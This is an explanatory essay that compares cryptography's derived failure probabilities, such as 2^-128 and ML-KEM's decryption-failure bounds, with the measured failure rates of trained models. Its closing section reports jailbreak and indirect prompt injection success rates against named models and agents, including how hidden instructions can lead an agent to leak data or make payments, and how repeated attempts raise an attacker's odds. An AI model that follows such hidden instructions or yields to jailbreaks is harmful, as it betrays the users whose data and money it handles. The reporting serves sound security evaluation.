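# Negligible failure probabilities in cryptography and measured failure rates of trained models

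## What do the two kinds of failure figure measure?

A failure probability is the chance that one use of a system ends in a defined failure. Cryptographers, who design ciphers, digital signatures and other schemes for protecting data, work with failure probabilities around 2^-128, or about 3 chances in 10^39. Trained models, such as image classifiers and chatbots, learn their behaviour from data rather than following rules written by a programmer. Their developers usually count failures on a finite set of test inputs and report them as a percentage. Because both fields attach a number to security, people have compared the two figures.

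In *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, a 2018 keynote at a workshop on deep learning and security, the University of Virginia computer scientist David Evans compared state-of-the-art attack success probabilities in three fields on a single slide. He gave 2^-128 for cryptography, 2^-32 for system security (the protection of operating systems, networks and ordinary software), and 2^0 or 2^-1, meaning certainty or one half, for adversarial machine learning (the study of inputs built to make a model err). Another column described proofs as "required" in cryptography, "common" in system security, and "making progress?" in machine learning. When he showed the table again in a later talk, *Can Machine Learning Ever Be Trustworthy?*, he had changed the question mark to an exclamation mark, but he added that there were huge gaps to close. These included unrealistic threat models (statements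 of what the attacker wants, knows and can do) and verification techniques that worked only for tiny models.

In *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Nicholas Carlini repeats the three figures, crediting Evans, and adds the point at which each field calls a system broken. These thresholds are 2^-127 for a cipher, 2^-20 for system security and 2^0 for machine learning. By these thresholds, cryptographers would give up a cipher over a factor of two that no user could notice, while a defence for a classifier counts as broken only once the attack always works. Carlini repeats the figures in *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning* with the verdict "We are crypto pre-Shannon", a reference to Claude Shannon, who gave cryptography its first formal notions in the 1940s.

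### How literally to take the comparison

These three figures are rhetorical orders of magnitude from the history of the debate, not scientific measurements.

The cryptographic entry measures the work needed to break a cipher. In an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, Carlini explained the threshold with AES-128, a standard cipher with a 128-bit key. Trying every key takes about 2^128 steps. Finding the key in 2^127 steps would still take longer than the universe has left, but cryptographers would call the cipher broken because attacks only get better. The 2^-128 on the slide expresses this work as a probability, the chance of guessing a random 128-bit key in one try.

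The slides offer no measurement for system security, and other experts have rated it much lower. Kocher (2002), a cryptographer writing about commercial products such as Windows XP, Linux and web browsers, gave most of them a "negligible probability of being very secure against creative attackers". That judgement is hard to reconcile with a figure of one success in four billion.

The machine learning entry has the most supporting data. Evans (2019), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, listed attacks that succeeded in 98.0% to 98.8% of cases against ordinary image classifiers, where the attacker had to cause one particular wrong label. Against classifiers trained to resist attack, where any wrong label counted as success, the rates were 65.2% for small colour photographs and 7.3% for handwritten digits. These rates are roughly 2^0, 2^-0.6 and 2^-3.8, so the entry was about right for most of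 these classifiers but overstated the failure rate of the one for handwritten digits. The figures do not cover current models, whose failure rates are also measured in percent.

The table converts the figures that come up most often. The decimals are rounded.

| Power of two | Power of ten | Percent | One in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^-1 | 5 × 10^-1 | 50% | 2 |
| 2^-6.6 | 10^-2 | 1% | 100 |
| 2^-19.9 | 10^-6 | 0.0001% | 1 million |
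| 2^-29.9 | 10^-9 | 0.0000001% | 1 billion |
| 2^-32 | 2.3 × 10^-10 | 0.000000023% | 4.3 billion |
| 2^-40 | 9.1 × 10^-13 | 0.000000000091% | 1.1 trillion |
| 2^-128 | 2.9 × 10^-39 | 2.9 × 10^-37 % | 3.4 × 10^38 |

### Failure conditions and input distributions

A failure probability has no meaning until someone has fixed two things. One is the failure condition, the rule that decides whether an output counts as a failure. The other is the source of randomness. For a model this is normally the input distribution, the source from which its inputs come. Write M for the model, D for the input distribution, and F for the failure condition, with F(x, M(x)) = 1 if the output on input x is a failure and 0 if it is not. Then

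p = Pr[ F(x, M(x)) = 1 ], with x drawn at random from D.

Testers cannot observe p, the probability that the model fails on an input drawn from a given distribution, directly. They estimate it by running the model on n inputs, counting k failures and publishing k/n, the measured failure rate. The estimate is for that distribution and that failure condition, and changing either gives a different p for the same model.

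Cryptographers choose failure conditions that favour the attacker. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) points out that an attack on a cipher can succeed without revealing a single bit of the key, because the attacker only has to distinguish the cipher's output from that of a random function. The paper itself studies an attack that copies a model's internal parameters by sending it queries, and there only a total break that recovers actual parameters is of interest. The two fields therefore count different events as failures, apart from any difference in how often those events happen.

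With chatbots, the condition is hard to write down. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the success criteria a tester has in mind, treated as an ideal oracle, from the judge that applies them in practice. The judge may be a person, a simple text search or another language model, and it often approximates the oracle poorly. Even a precise rule can fail to measure safety. In the paper's example, a response is undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus", a rule that nobody could misapply but that has nothing to do with safety.

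They study the attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that the judge marks as successful, and treat it as an estimate of an underlying success probability. That probability depends on the success criteria, the distribution over the attacker's goals (for a chatbot, the harmful requests), and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and knowledge of the model. These conditions can change the rate considerably. In an example from Evans's 2018 talk, an attacker who knew about a detector for manipulated images succeeded between 1% and 68% of the time, depending on which wrong answer the attacker wanted and how much the image was allowed to change.

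The number of tries also matters. In an experiment with 100 harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues raised a language model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. The average success rate of single attempts stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success probabilities of individual prompts became much more varied. Two models with the same single-attempt rate of 30% can differ in how much repeated tries help an attacker. If 30% of the prompts always work and the others never do, trying again doesn't help. If every prompt works 30% of the time, an attacker with four independent tries succeeds with probability 1 - 0.7^4, about 76%. In the interview, Carlini made the same point about classifiers that keep 70% accuracy under attack, saying that an attacker who sees that figure will conclude that they should try four times.

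### Average case and worst case

The probability p above is an average-case figure, which weights each input by how often it occurs. A worst-case figure measures whether any input in some set S leads to failure, however rarely that input would normally occur. For a model that always gives the same output for the same input, the worst-case figure is 1 if S contains a failing input and 0 if it doesn't. A model can have p = 10^-9 on ordinary inputs and still have a worst-case figure of 1.

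Between the two lies a mixed quantity that is common in research on image classifiers. Evans's 2019 course gives it under the name adversarial risk:

Pr[ some x' within distance ε of x has M(x') ≠ the true class of x' ], with x drawn at random from D.

Here the figure is an average over random starting images, but an opponent may alter each image in the worst way that the limit ε allows. Training methods differ in the same way. Ordinary training lowers the expected loss (a numerical penalty for error) over the data, while adversarial training lowers the expected worst loss that an allowed alteration can cause.

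The appropriate figure depends on where the failures come from. Average failure rates are often sufficient for accidents, such as worn parts or honest mistakes, because accidents don't target a system's weak spot the way an intelligent opponent does. Galbraith's *Security levels in cryptography* gives the example of an algorithm that succeeds with probability 1/2^10, or about 0.1%. That success rate would make the algorithm useless in a number theory software package, but it would be fatal to a cryptosystem if the algorithm were an attack.

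### Negligible functions and security parameters

Cryptographers call a chance of failure "negligible" in a technical sense. A positive function μ(n) is negligible if, for every positive polynomial q, there is a number n0 such that

μ(n) < 1/q(n) for all n > n0.

A function μ(n) is negligible if it shrinks faster than the inverse of every polynomial in n. The security parameter n is an adjustable number, such as the length of a key in bits, that sets how hard a scheme is to break. The functions 2^-n and n^(-log n) are negligible, but 1/n^100 is not.

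The cut-off has practical consequences. *The negligible, the noticeable and the overwhelming* compares two procedures whose failure probability falls as the parameter k grows. A probability that falls as 2^-k reaches 2^-90 at k = 90, while one that falls as 1/k^2 reaches it only at k = 2^45, about 35 trillion. A negligible chance of success also remains negligible when an attacker repeats the attack a number of times that grows only polynomially in n. By contrast, the attacker above went from a 30% chance of success to 76% in four tries.

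Strictly speaking, only a function can be negligible, and 2^-128 is the value of the negligible function 2^-n at n = 128. *A note on negligible functions* (Bellare, 1997) describes its main result as purely about functions, although its motivation is cryptographic. This is a more serious obstacle to calling a trained model's failure rate negligible than the size of the rate. A cipher designer who wants more margin can lengthen the key, and each added bit doubles the work of an exhaustive search. The obvious equivalents in a model, such as the number of parameters or the amount of training data, come with no guarantee that increasing them will make the failure rate fall faster than every inverse polynomial, as a negligible function must.

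Even within cryptography 2^-128 is not the universal standard. Designers distinguish two security parameters. The computational parameter, often written κ, governs attacks that an adversary can pursue offline with as much computing as it can afford, and typical values are 128 or 256. The statistical parameter, σ, governs attacks that extra computing does not help, for instance when an interactive protocol gives a cheat one chance to guess a random value. Typical values there are 40 or 80. A protocol with both parameters fails with probability at most

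2^-σ + ν(κ),

where ν is a negligible function that depends on the adversary's resources. With σ = 40 the first term alone allows a failure about once in a trillion runs, and a longer key does nothing to reduce it. Cryptographers accept the larger figure because the attacker cannot rehearse: each guess costs a live run of the protocol.

### A derived figure and an observed one

Set out in full, a cryptographic claim has the following form:

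for every attacker A whose work stays within a budget t, Pr[ A succeeds ] ≤ ε.

The claim covers every attacker, including those nobody has yet imagined. Cryptographers derive ε from the design of the scheme and assumptions about which problems are hard, rather than by running attacks and counting the successes, so it is conditional on those assumptions. The claim must also specify the attacker's budget. Bernstein (2015) gives a typical design goal, that the attacker should have at most one chance in a billion of breaking the system "using the available resources". He also notes that for some attacks, including the leading method for factoring large integers, the chance of success jumps very quickly from 0 to 1 once the attacker's budget passes a threshold. A probability stated without a budget would give little information about such a system.

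Testers, by contrast, measure a model's failure rate after developers have finished the model, by running particular inputs through it and counting the failures. The result covers only the attackers that somebody thought of and tried. Chouldechova and colleagues give an invented example in which one attack method succeeds 65% of the time and another 40%. These figures accurately describe the attempts made, but concluding that the first method is better in general requires an inference about attempts nobody has made, which needs a defined population and a valid judge.

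The two figures also differ in who supplies the randomness. In cryptography, the defender picks a key at random and keeps it secret, so the attacker faces the same odds however cleverly they choose a target. In a model test, the randomness comes from whoever assembled the inputs. Once the model is in use, an attacker can choose the input, so the distribution D may no longer describe the inputs the model receives.

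In his 2019 course, Evans asked whether machine learning could reach threat models as precise as those of cryptography and prove strong notions of security for them. Several narrower questions come first. If the cryptographic figure is derived, what does the derivation assume about the cipher, the key and the machine that runs it? If the model figure is a count, how often do current models fail, how low a rate can a count support, and can anyone estimate failures too rare to appear in a sample? It is also unclear how far an attacker who picks the inputs can raise a low average failure rate, and whether several unreliable models can check one another well enough to do better than any of them alone. In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, some of the most important failures may lack a failure condition precise enough for either kind of figure, which makes it hard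 to say what target would be reasonable.

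## Where does cryptography get 2^-128, and what does the figure leave out?

The simplest way to derive 2^-128 is to consider an attacker who guesses a secret key. The same kind of calculation applies to schemes that can fail even without an attacker. The resulting probabilities are far too small to confirm by testing, and they hold only under certain conditions.

### Guessing a key

A 128-bit key is a string of 128 zeros and ones, so there are 2^128 possible keys. Suppose a computer picks one uniformly at random, meaning that every key has the same chance. An attacker who knows nothing else about the key and tries q different keys finds the right one with probability

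q / 2^128.

All 128-bit keys are equally likely, so the order in which an attacker guesses them makes no difference. One guess succeeds with probability 2^-128, and the attacker needs 2^127 guesses for a 50% chance of finding the key.

The Bitcoin network shows roughly how much computing a very rich attacker could afford. Its computers mostly run a hash function, which turns data into a short scrambled string. *Exahash, Zettahash, Yottahash* (Cook, 2026) puts the network's total at around 10^21 hashes per second. Suppose an attacker had equipment on this scale that could test a key as fast as it computes a hash. In a year it would test about 3.2 × 10^28 keys, or 2^94.7. The chance of finding a particular 128-bit key in that year would be 2^94.7 / 2^128 = 2^-33.3, about one in 11 billion, and trying every key would take about 11 billion years.

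That chance is for one particular key. If a billion people had each encrypted the same known block of data under their own key, the attacker could compare every trial with all billion results at once. The chance of finding at least one key within the year would then be about 9%.

Designers can reduce an attacker's chance of guessing a key by making it longer. Each added bit halves that chance and gives the user only one more bit to store and process. The AES cipher encrypts each block of data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key (AES-128) and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key (AES-256). The longer key therefore requires about 40% more work from the user, but it reduces the chance of a correct guess by a factor of 2^128. Few other branches of engineering can reduce risk so much with so little extra work, although randomised algorithms come close when they repeat independent trials.

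Brute force can find short keys, which lack this margin. *Verifiable brute force strength* reports that the volunteer network distributed.net found a 56-bit key and a 64-bit key this way in a public contest that RSA Laboratories ran from 1997 to 2007, and that it began work on a 72-bit key in December 2002. The attacker in the example above would need about 0.018 seconds to try every 64-bit key and about five seconds to try every 72-bit key.

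### A failure nobody has to observe

ML-KEM is a key-encapsulation mechanism, a method for two parties to agree on a secret key over a public channel. One party, Alice, generates a public key and a private key. The other, Bob, uses the public key to produce a secret K and a ciphertext, and sends her the ciphertext. Alice uses her private key to compute her copy of the secret, K', from the ciphertext. With most older methods the two copies always match. In ML-KEM they can differ, because Alice and Bob add small random errors to their calculations to hide their secrets from eavesdroppers, and these errors occasionally add up to enough to change a bit of the message Alice decrypts.

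*Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2024) gives the probability that K' differs from K for the three approved versions as 2^-138.8 for ML-KEM-512, 2^-164.8 for ML-KEM-768 and 2^-174.8 for ML-KEM-1024. These rates are too low to measure. Running ML-KEM-768 as often as the Bitcoin network computes hashes would produce, on average, about one failure in 10^21 years.

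The designers could calculate the rates because they chose the distribution of the random errors. The scheme works with whole numbers modulo 3329, so counting starts again from zero after 3328. Bob encodes a 0 bit as 0 and a 1 bit as roughly half of 3329. When Alice decrypts, she gets the encoded bit plus some noise and picks whichever of the two values is nearer. She reads the bit wrongly only if the noise exceeds about a quarter of 3329, or 832.

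Leaving aside some rounding that shortens the ciphertext, the noise has the form

noise = ⟨e, r⟩ - ⟨s, e1⟩ + e2,

where the letters stand for lists of small random numbers, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. For each bit of the message in ML-KEM-768, each pair of brackets contains 768 products. Every entry is -2, -1, 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. A computer combines these distributions to get the distribution of the total and adds up the probability beyond the threshold. It does this for all 256 bits of the message and sums the results, since the chance that at least one bit fails cannot exceed the sum of the individual chances.

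A rough calculation shows why the failure probability is so small. The noise in ML-KEM-768, including the error from rounding the first part of the ciphertext, has a standard deviation of about 47. Subtracting the largest error that rounding the second part can cause leaves a margin of about 727, which is more than 15 standard deviations.

A designer who knew only the range and variance of the noise could bound the failure probability with a general formula such as Bernstein's inequality. *Probabilistic modeling of decryption-failure bounds in CRYSTALS-Kyber under the post-quantum threat model* (Yavas, Chen and Kadlec, 2026) compares such bounds with exact calculations for Kyber, the scheme from which NIST derived ML-KEM. The Bernstein-type bounds consistently overestimated the failure probability, by several orders of magnitude. An overestimate does not weaken security, but it can lead a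 designer to choose a larger margin than the scheme needs.

An exact calculation can still start from the wrong distribution. In *Formally Verified Correctness Bounds for Lattice-Based Cryptography*, Barbosa, Kannwischer and colleagues (2025) point out that the published ML-KEM figures were calculated as if the rounding errors came from rounding uniformly random numbers. They used proof-checking software to confirm the figures under this simplification. Without the simplification, they could prove only much weaker bounds, which hold only if the mathematical problem behind ML-KEM is hard. They also examined FrodoKEM, a more conservative scheme whose bounds do not need the simplification.

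| Scheme | Failure rate in the NIST standard | Bound with the simplification | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | 2^-138.8 | – | – |
| ML-KEM-768 | 2^-164.8 | 2^-164 | 2^-80 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 2^-174.8 | 2^-174 | 2^-95 |
| FrodoKEM-640 | – | – | 2^-138 |
| FrodoKEM-976 | – | – | 2^-199 |
| FrodoKEM-1344 | – | – | 2^-252 |

For ML-KEM-768, the published failure probability is smaller than the proved one by a factor of about 2^84. Barbosa and colleagues do not believe the published figures are wrong, and they leave open whether a better proof could close the gap. In an evaluation for CRYPTREC, the Japanese government's cryptography review project, PQShield (2026) judged failure rates of 2^-139 to 2^-174 operationally safe. For honest users, even 2^-80 would be low enough, since it is about one failure in 10^24 exchanges.

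The calculated failure rates for ML-KEM apply to ciphertexts generated as the standard prescribes, but an attacker can use a great deal of computation to search for valid ciphertexts that are more likely than average to fail. Bernstein made this point on the mailing list for TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, when he objected to a statement that no implementation was ever likely to encounter an ML-KEM failure. He added that Kyber's original documentation had described one search strategy as probably the best, and that it turned out not to be.

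### Concrete security

Decryption failures can reveal information about the private key, so cryptographers include them when calculating how likely an attacker is to break the scheme. A concrete security claim gives numbers for the attacker's running time t and for ε, the upper limit on the attacker's chance of success.

The definition of success is demanding. In one standard test, the attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, and has to say which it was. Blind guessing gives a 50% chance, so cryptographers measure the attacker's advantage,

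advantage = | Pr[the attacker answers correctly] - 1/2 |.

An advantage of 2^-128 means that the attacker does better than a coin toss by that amount, even though they chose both messages.

To bound the advantage, cryptographers use a proof called a reduction. They show how to turn any successful attack on the scheme into a method for solving a mathematical problem that researchers believe is hard. For ML-KEM this is Module Learning With Errors (MLWE), which is related to recovering secret numbers from a collection of linear equations that random noise has made slightly wrong. Suppose an attacker could break the scheme in time t with advantage ε. The reduction uses that attacker as a component to build an algorithm that solves the hard problem in a slightly longer time t', with a success measure of at least ε/L, where L is a factor lost in the conversion. If no algorithm with running time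 t' can do better than ε', then ε cannot exceed L × ε'. Including decryption failures, and leaving out smaller terms, the bound looks like this:

ε ≤ L × ε' + δ(q).

Here δ(q) limits the chance that an attacker who evaluates the scheme's hash functions q times can cause a decryption failure.

Both terms affect the choice of parameters. If a reduction loses a factor L of 2^20, a designer who wants ε to be at most 2^-128 needs a problem that attackers can solve with probability no higher than about 2^-148. The decryption term is why the gap between 2^-164 and 2^-80 matters for ML-KEM-768. The 2^-164 figure would add almost nothing to the attacker's chance, but the proved figure of 2^-80 would by itself keep the bound well above 2^-128.

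In practice, the numbers depend on known attacks as well as proofs. NIST describes the proof for ML-KEM as asymptotic, meaning that it concerns what happens as the parameters grow, and as relying on a heuristic model. The agency estimated the strength of each version from the best known attacks. AES has no reduction to a separate hard problem. Cryptographers assume that nobody can do much better than q/2^128 against AES-128, and the evidence is more than two decades of failed attempts to prove that assumption wrong.

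### How cryptographers probe the margin

Those attempts rarely target the whole cipher. AES-128 scrambles each block of data in ten similar rounds, and researchers usually attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much of the design they can defeat. In 2010 they found the first attack on a seven-round version that was faster than trying every key. It took about 2^116 steps, and by 2013 they had reduced that to 2^99.

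In July 2026, Nasr and Carlini's *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* reduced it again, to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 steps, depending on how one counts them. Both researchers work at the AI company Anthropic, and they report that a language model discovered the improvements without human help. Nobody can run an attack of this size, so they checked it by writing a machine-checked proof of one key property, running the complete attack on a much smaller cipher with the same structure, and timing the individual operations. The study had not been peer reviewed when Live Science covered it in *AI found a weakness in one of the world's most studied encryption*.

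The result does not break full ten-round AES-128. Even against seven rounds, the attacker needs the encryptions of 2^105 blocks they choose, about 6 × 10^32 bytes, all under the same key. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), an independent walkthrough, calls it an incremental improvement to an impractical attack. Since 2010, the work needed to attack seven rounds has fallen by a factor of about 2^25.

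The best attacks that Nasr and Carlini cite against all ten rounds of AES-128 are only about four times faster than brute force, taking about 2^126 steps instead of 2^128. AES-128 would already count as broken under the strict threshold of 2^127 that Carlini described, yet he and Nasr write that the full cipher "has remained robust". A fourfold speedup would raise the chance that the attacker with a Bitcoin-sized budget succeeds in a year from about one in 11 billion to roughly one in 3 billion.

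Other schemes have lost far more security. In 2022, researchers published a practical way to recover the secret keys of SIKE, a key-encapsulation mechanism that was still a candidate in NIST's search for quantum-resistant standards. The attack worked because the underlying problem was not hard in the form SIKE used, not because attackers could make more guesses.

HAWK, a candidate for a digital signature standard, suffered a serious attack in July 2026. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview took a few hours on one server to turn two HAWK-256 challenge keys into keys good enough to forge signatures. No deployed system used the scheme. Roberta Faux, head of cryptography at the company Arqit, told Live Science that perhaps a few dozen people in the world seriously examine such a candidate, and that the result mostly showed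 how limited this review is. AES has had many more years of scrutiny, so its security assumption deserves more confidence than HAWK's did, although nobody can reliably quantify the difference.

### What the figure is conditional on

Besides a sound hardness assumption, the formula q/2^128 requires a uniformly random key. If a faulty generator can produce only 2^32 different 128-bit keys, the attacker described above could try them all in about four trillionths of a second. NIST's failure rates for ML-KEM likewise depend on random seeds, a working random number generator, hash functions that behave like random functions, and no interference with the messages.

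The code also has to be correct. NIST warns that an implementation can follow its standard and still be insecure, and it forbids floating-point arithmetic in ML-KEM because rounding errors can produce wrong results. Programmers try to reduce this risk with formal verification, which checks code by mathematical proof. In *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale*, Kostic, Becker and colleagues describe a verified version of ML-KEM for the cryptographic library behind billions of daily operations at Amazon's cloud service. Such a proof can rule out many programming errors, but it cannot show that MLWE is hard.

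Even correct code can leak secrets through the hardware it runs on. *Formal Methods-Assisted Chosen Ciphertext Attacks on PQC CRYSTALS-Kyber Using Electromagnetic Emanations* (Makaram, Ranney and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent work has found Kyber vulnerable to attackers who measure a device's power use or electromagnetic emissions. The concrete security bound does not apply to these attackers, because they have information that the mathematical model does not give them.

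The security of an AES implementation depends heavily on the threat model. Researchers have built neural networks that compute AES exactly when the inputs are zeros and ones, but these networks also accept numbers in between. *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography* (Kim and Lee, 2026) explains that an attacker who can submit such numbers can recover key material. The designers had proposed a protective transformation that they proved secure, but the paper also presents an attack on the protected version that exploits floating-point arithmetic. The security analysis of AES never considered an attacker who could submit values between zero and one.

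### Adding the chance that the assumptions are wrong

These conditions can go into the calculation. Let X be the event that the system fails and A the event that all the assumptions and arguments behind the stated figure are sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from a standard identity:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The stated figure is P(X | A), the probability of failure if everything behind it is sound. No probability exceeds 1, so replacing P(A) and P(X | not A) by 1 gives an upper bound. For a single guess at a 128-bit key it is

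P(failure) ≤ P(assumptions wrong) + 2^-128.

In their main example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They suppose that the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so the answer would still be about one in a million if the report had given 2^-128 instead.

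Ord and colleagues give several reasons for thinking that one in a thousand is not too pessimistic. In one statistical model, between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted under close scrutiny. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill, about 1% to 2% of drug administrations involved a dose error. They also discuss a safety analysis for a particle collider that put one disaster risk below 2 × 10^-9 per year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps, and a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that it was wrong somewhere. Other researchers found a gap in the reasoning after the collider had been running for five years.

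They divide the possible mistakes into errors of theory, model and calculation. For ML-KEM, the hardness of MLWE is part of the theory, the simplified rounding errors are part of the model, and a bug in the software that adds up the probabilities would be an error of calculation. Barbosa and colleagues mostly reduced the chance of a calculation error, but they could not justify the simplified model. A similar problem had already arisen with Kyber, a scheme in the same family. In *Verification of Correctness and Security Properties for CRYSTALS-KYBER*, Kreuzer (2024) tried to check Kyber's published argument about decryption failures by machine. She found the argument flawed and could formalise it only for a modified failure bound.

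When the stated probability is close to zero, doubt about the argument nearly always raises the estimate, because almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a flawed argument can also overstate a risk.

The upper bound can still be much too pessimistic for cryptography, because assumptions can be slightly wrong. The two-bit attack on AES-128 disproved the assumption that nothing beats brute force, but changed an attacker's practical chances very little. The simplification behind ML-KEM's failure rate could also be inaccurate without making failures common, since the proved bound of 2^-80 would still hold if MLWE is hard. By contrast, SIKE lost almost all its security when the assumption behind it failed. A realistic estimate would need the probability of each kind of error and the damage it would do, and cryptographers do not have good data on either.

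### Is the conditional figure still useful?

*Probing the Improbable* has been used to argue that we learn very little from tiny risk estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses a physicist who, in spoken remarks, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10^-40, which is about a thirtieth of 2^-128. It cites another physicist, Lisa Randall, for the view that a prediction of low risk is meaningless if its assumptions are much more uncertain than the prediction.

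For a cryptographic key, the figure of 2^-128 is meaningful, but it supports only the narrow claim that guessing will not be the cause of failure. Exhaustive search did break the 56-bit and 64-bit keys in the RSA contest. Moving to 128 bits removed a cause that could produce failure with near certainty, and let engineers work on other causes, such as bad random numbers and hardware that leaks information.

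A low conditional figure also matters when people use a system many times. If the assumptions hold and each of N uses fails with probability at most 2^-128, then

P(at least one failure in N uses) ≤ P(assumptions wrong) + N × 2^-128.

For 2^60 uses, about a billion billion, the second part is still only 2^-68. If the conditional figure were 2^-40 per use, at least one failure would be almost certain, even if every assumption were correct. The doubt about shared assumptions does not grow with N in the same way because it applies once to the whole system, but if a shared assumption fails, it can expose every user at the same time.

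The 2^-128 figure is the chance of guessing an AES-128 key in a single try, and it leaves out the chance that someone will find a practical attack on the cipher. If an engineer puts the chance of such an attack at one in a million, that is more than 10^32 times as large as 2^-128, so reducing the chance of a correct guess to 2^-256 would not noticeably reduce the total risk. Longer keys can still help against attackers who make enormous numbers of guesses or target many keys at once, but they don't fix a faulty random number generator.

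To reduce the larger term, engineers need evidence about the assumptions. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people reproduce the calculations and supporting the same conclusion with independent arguments, so that one can hold if another fails. Cryptographers can similarly combine two key-encapsulation mechanisms that rest on different hard problems, so that an attacker has to defeat both. The combination needs its own analysis, since NIST warns that a combined scheme may lack the security of the ML-KEM inside it. The benefit also depends on how independent the two mechanisms are, because both will fail if they take their keys from the same faulty random number generator.

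## How often do current models fail when tested?

Testers have to count a trained model's failures. AI companies publish many of these counts in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. In tests published in 2026, failure rates ranged from about 0.01% to more than 90%.

Testers often choose difficult inputs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on the company's main safety benchmarks don't represent average use, because OpenAI built the benchmarks from conversations that earlier models had handled badly.

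### Harmful answers under attack

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to provide help it should refuse. Researchers at Cisco tried to jailbreak 15 commercial models from five companies, using 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 conversations in which the attacker could continue after a refusal. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives these attack success rates:

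| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

GPT-5.4 did better than Claude Opus 4.6 on single prompts and worse in conversations. If Cisco divided the work evenly, each model faced about 2,000 single prompts but only 97 conversations, so a different result in one conversation would change a model's conversation failure rate by about one percentage point. Grok 4.1 Fast failed in 88.3% of conversations with its reasoning mode off and 43.5% with it on. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the researchers found no public benchmark or system card that showed this kind of variation.

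OpenAI used a stricter count for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026. An automated attacker gets n attempts and adjusts its strategy as it goes, and the model passes only if no attempt produces help that could meaningfully contribute to harm. OpenAI ran this test without the filters it uses in its products. Astra did better than earlier models, even though these attackers differed from the ones OpenAI had used in training. But OpenAI had to adjust the refusal boundaries of its next models after finding "regressions in jailbreak resistance", according to a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

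### Prompt injection against agents

An agent is a model that can act through tools, for example by browsing the web, running code or sending messages. As Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain, agents process emails, documents and code from outside sources, and an attacker can hide instructions in that material, which is called indirect prompt injection. The attack succeeds if the agent follows the hidden instructions, for example by leaking data or making a payment.

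The security company Gray Swan collects prompt injection attacks in public competitions and turns them into a benchmark. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5. An attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. For the previous model, Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

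OpenAI also published results on Gray Swan's benchmark, using 1,810 attacks from the first months of 2026. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol now has two published rates, 20.0% and 27.0%, on what looks like the same test. The selection of attacks or the model's settings probably differed, so comparing Astra's 8.5% directly with Opus 5's 2.0% is risky. Gray Swan later published its own comparison. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest attack success rate, 2.3% within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, 94.3%.

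OpenAI's internal test of indirect injection shows a larger improvement than Gray Swan's external benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3.77% of queries in the internal test and Astra on 0.21%, an eighteenfold reduction, while the failure rate on the external benchmark fell by a factor of about three. The tests count different things, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. OpenAI's internal tests use GPT-Red, an automated attacker that the company also uses in training its models. Astra may have become better at resisting this attacker in particular, as well as prompt injection in general.

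The agent's tools and safeguards can make an even bigger difference. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. It also reports that attacks on Opus 4.8, running as a browser agent with extended reasoning, succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios.

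### From one attempt to a persistent attacker

With k independent attempts, each succeeding with probability p, an attacker's chance of at least one success is

1 - (1 - p)^k.

A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeds 0.2% of the time. At that rate, an agent that reads five pages with hidden instructions during one task has about a 1.0% chance of following at least one of them. An attacker who tries 15 times has a 3.0% chance of success. The same model therefore has a failure rate of 0.2% per attempt, 1.0% per task or 3.0% per attacker.

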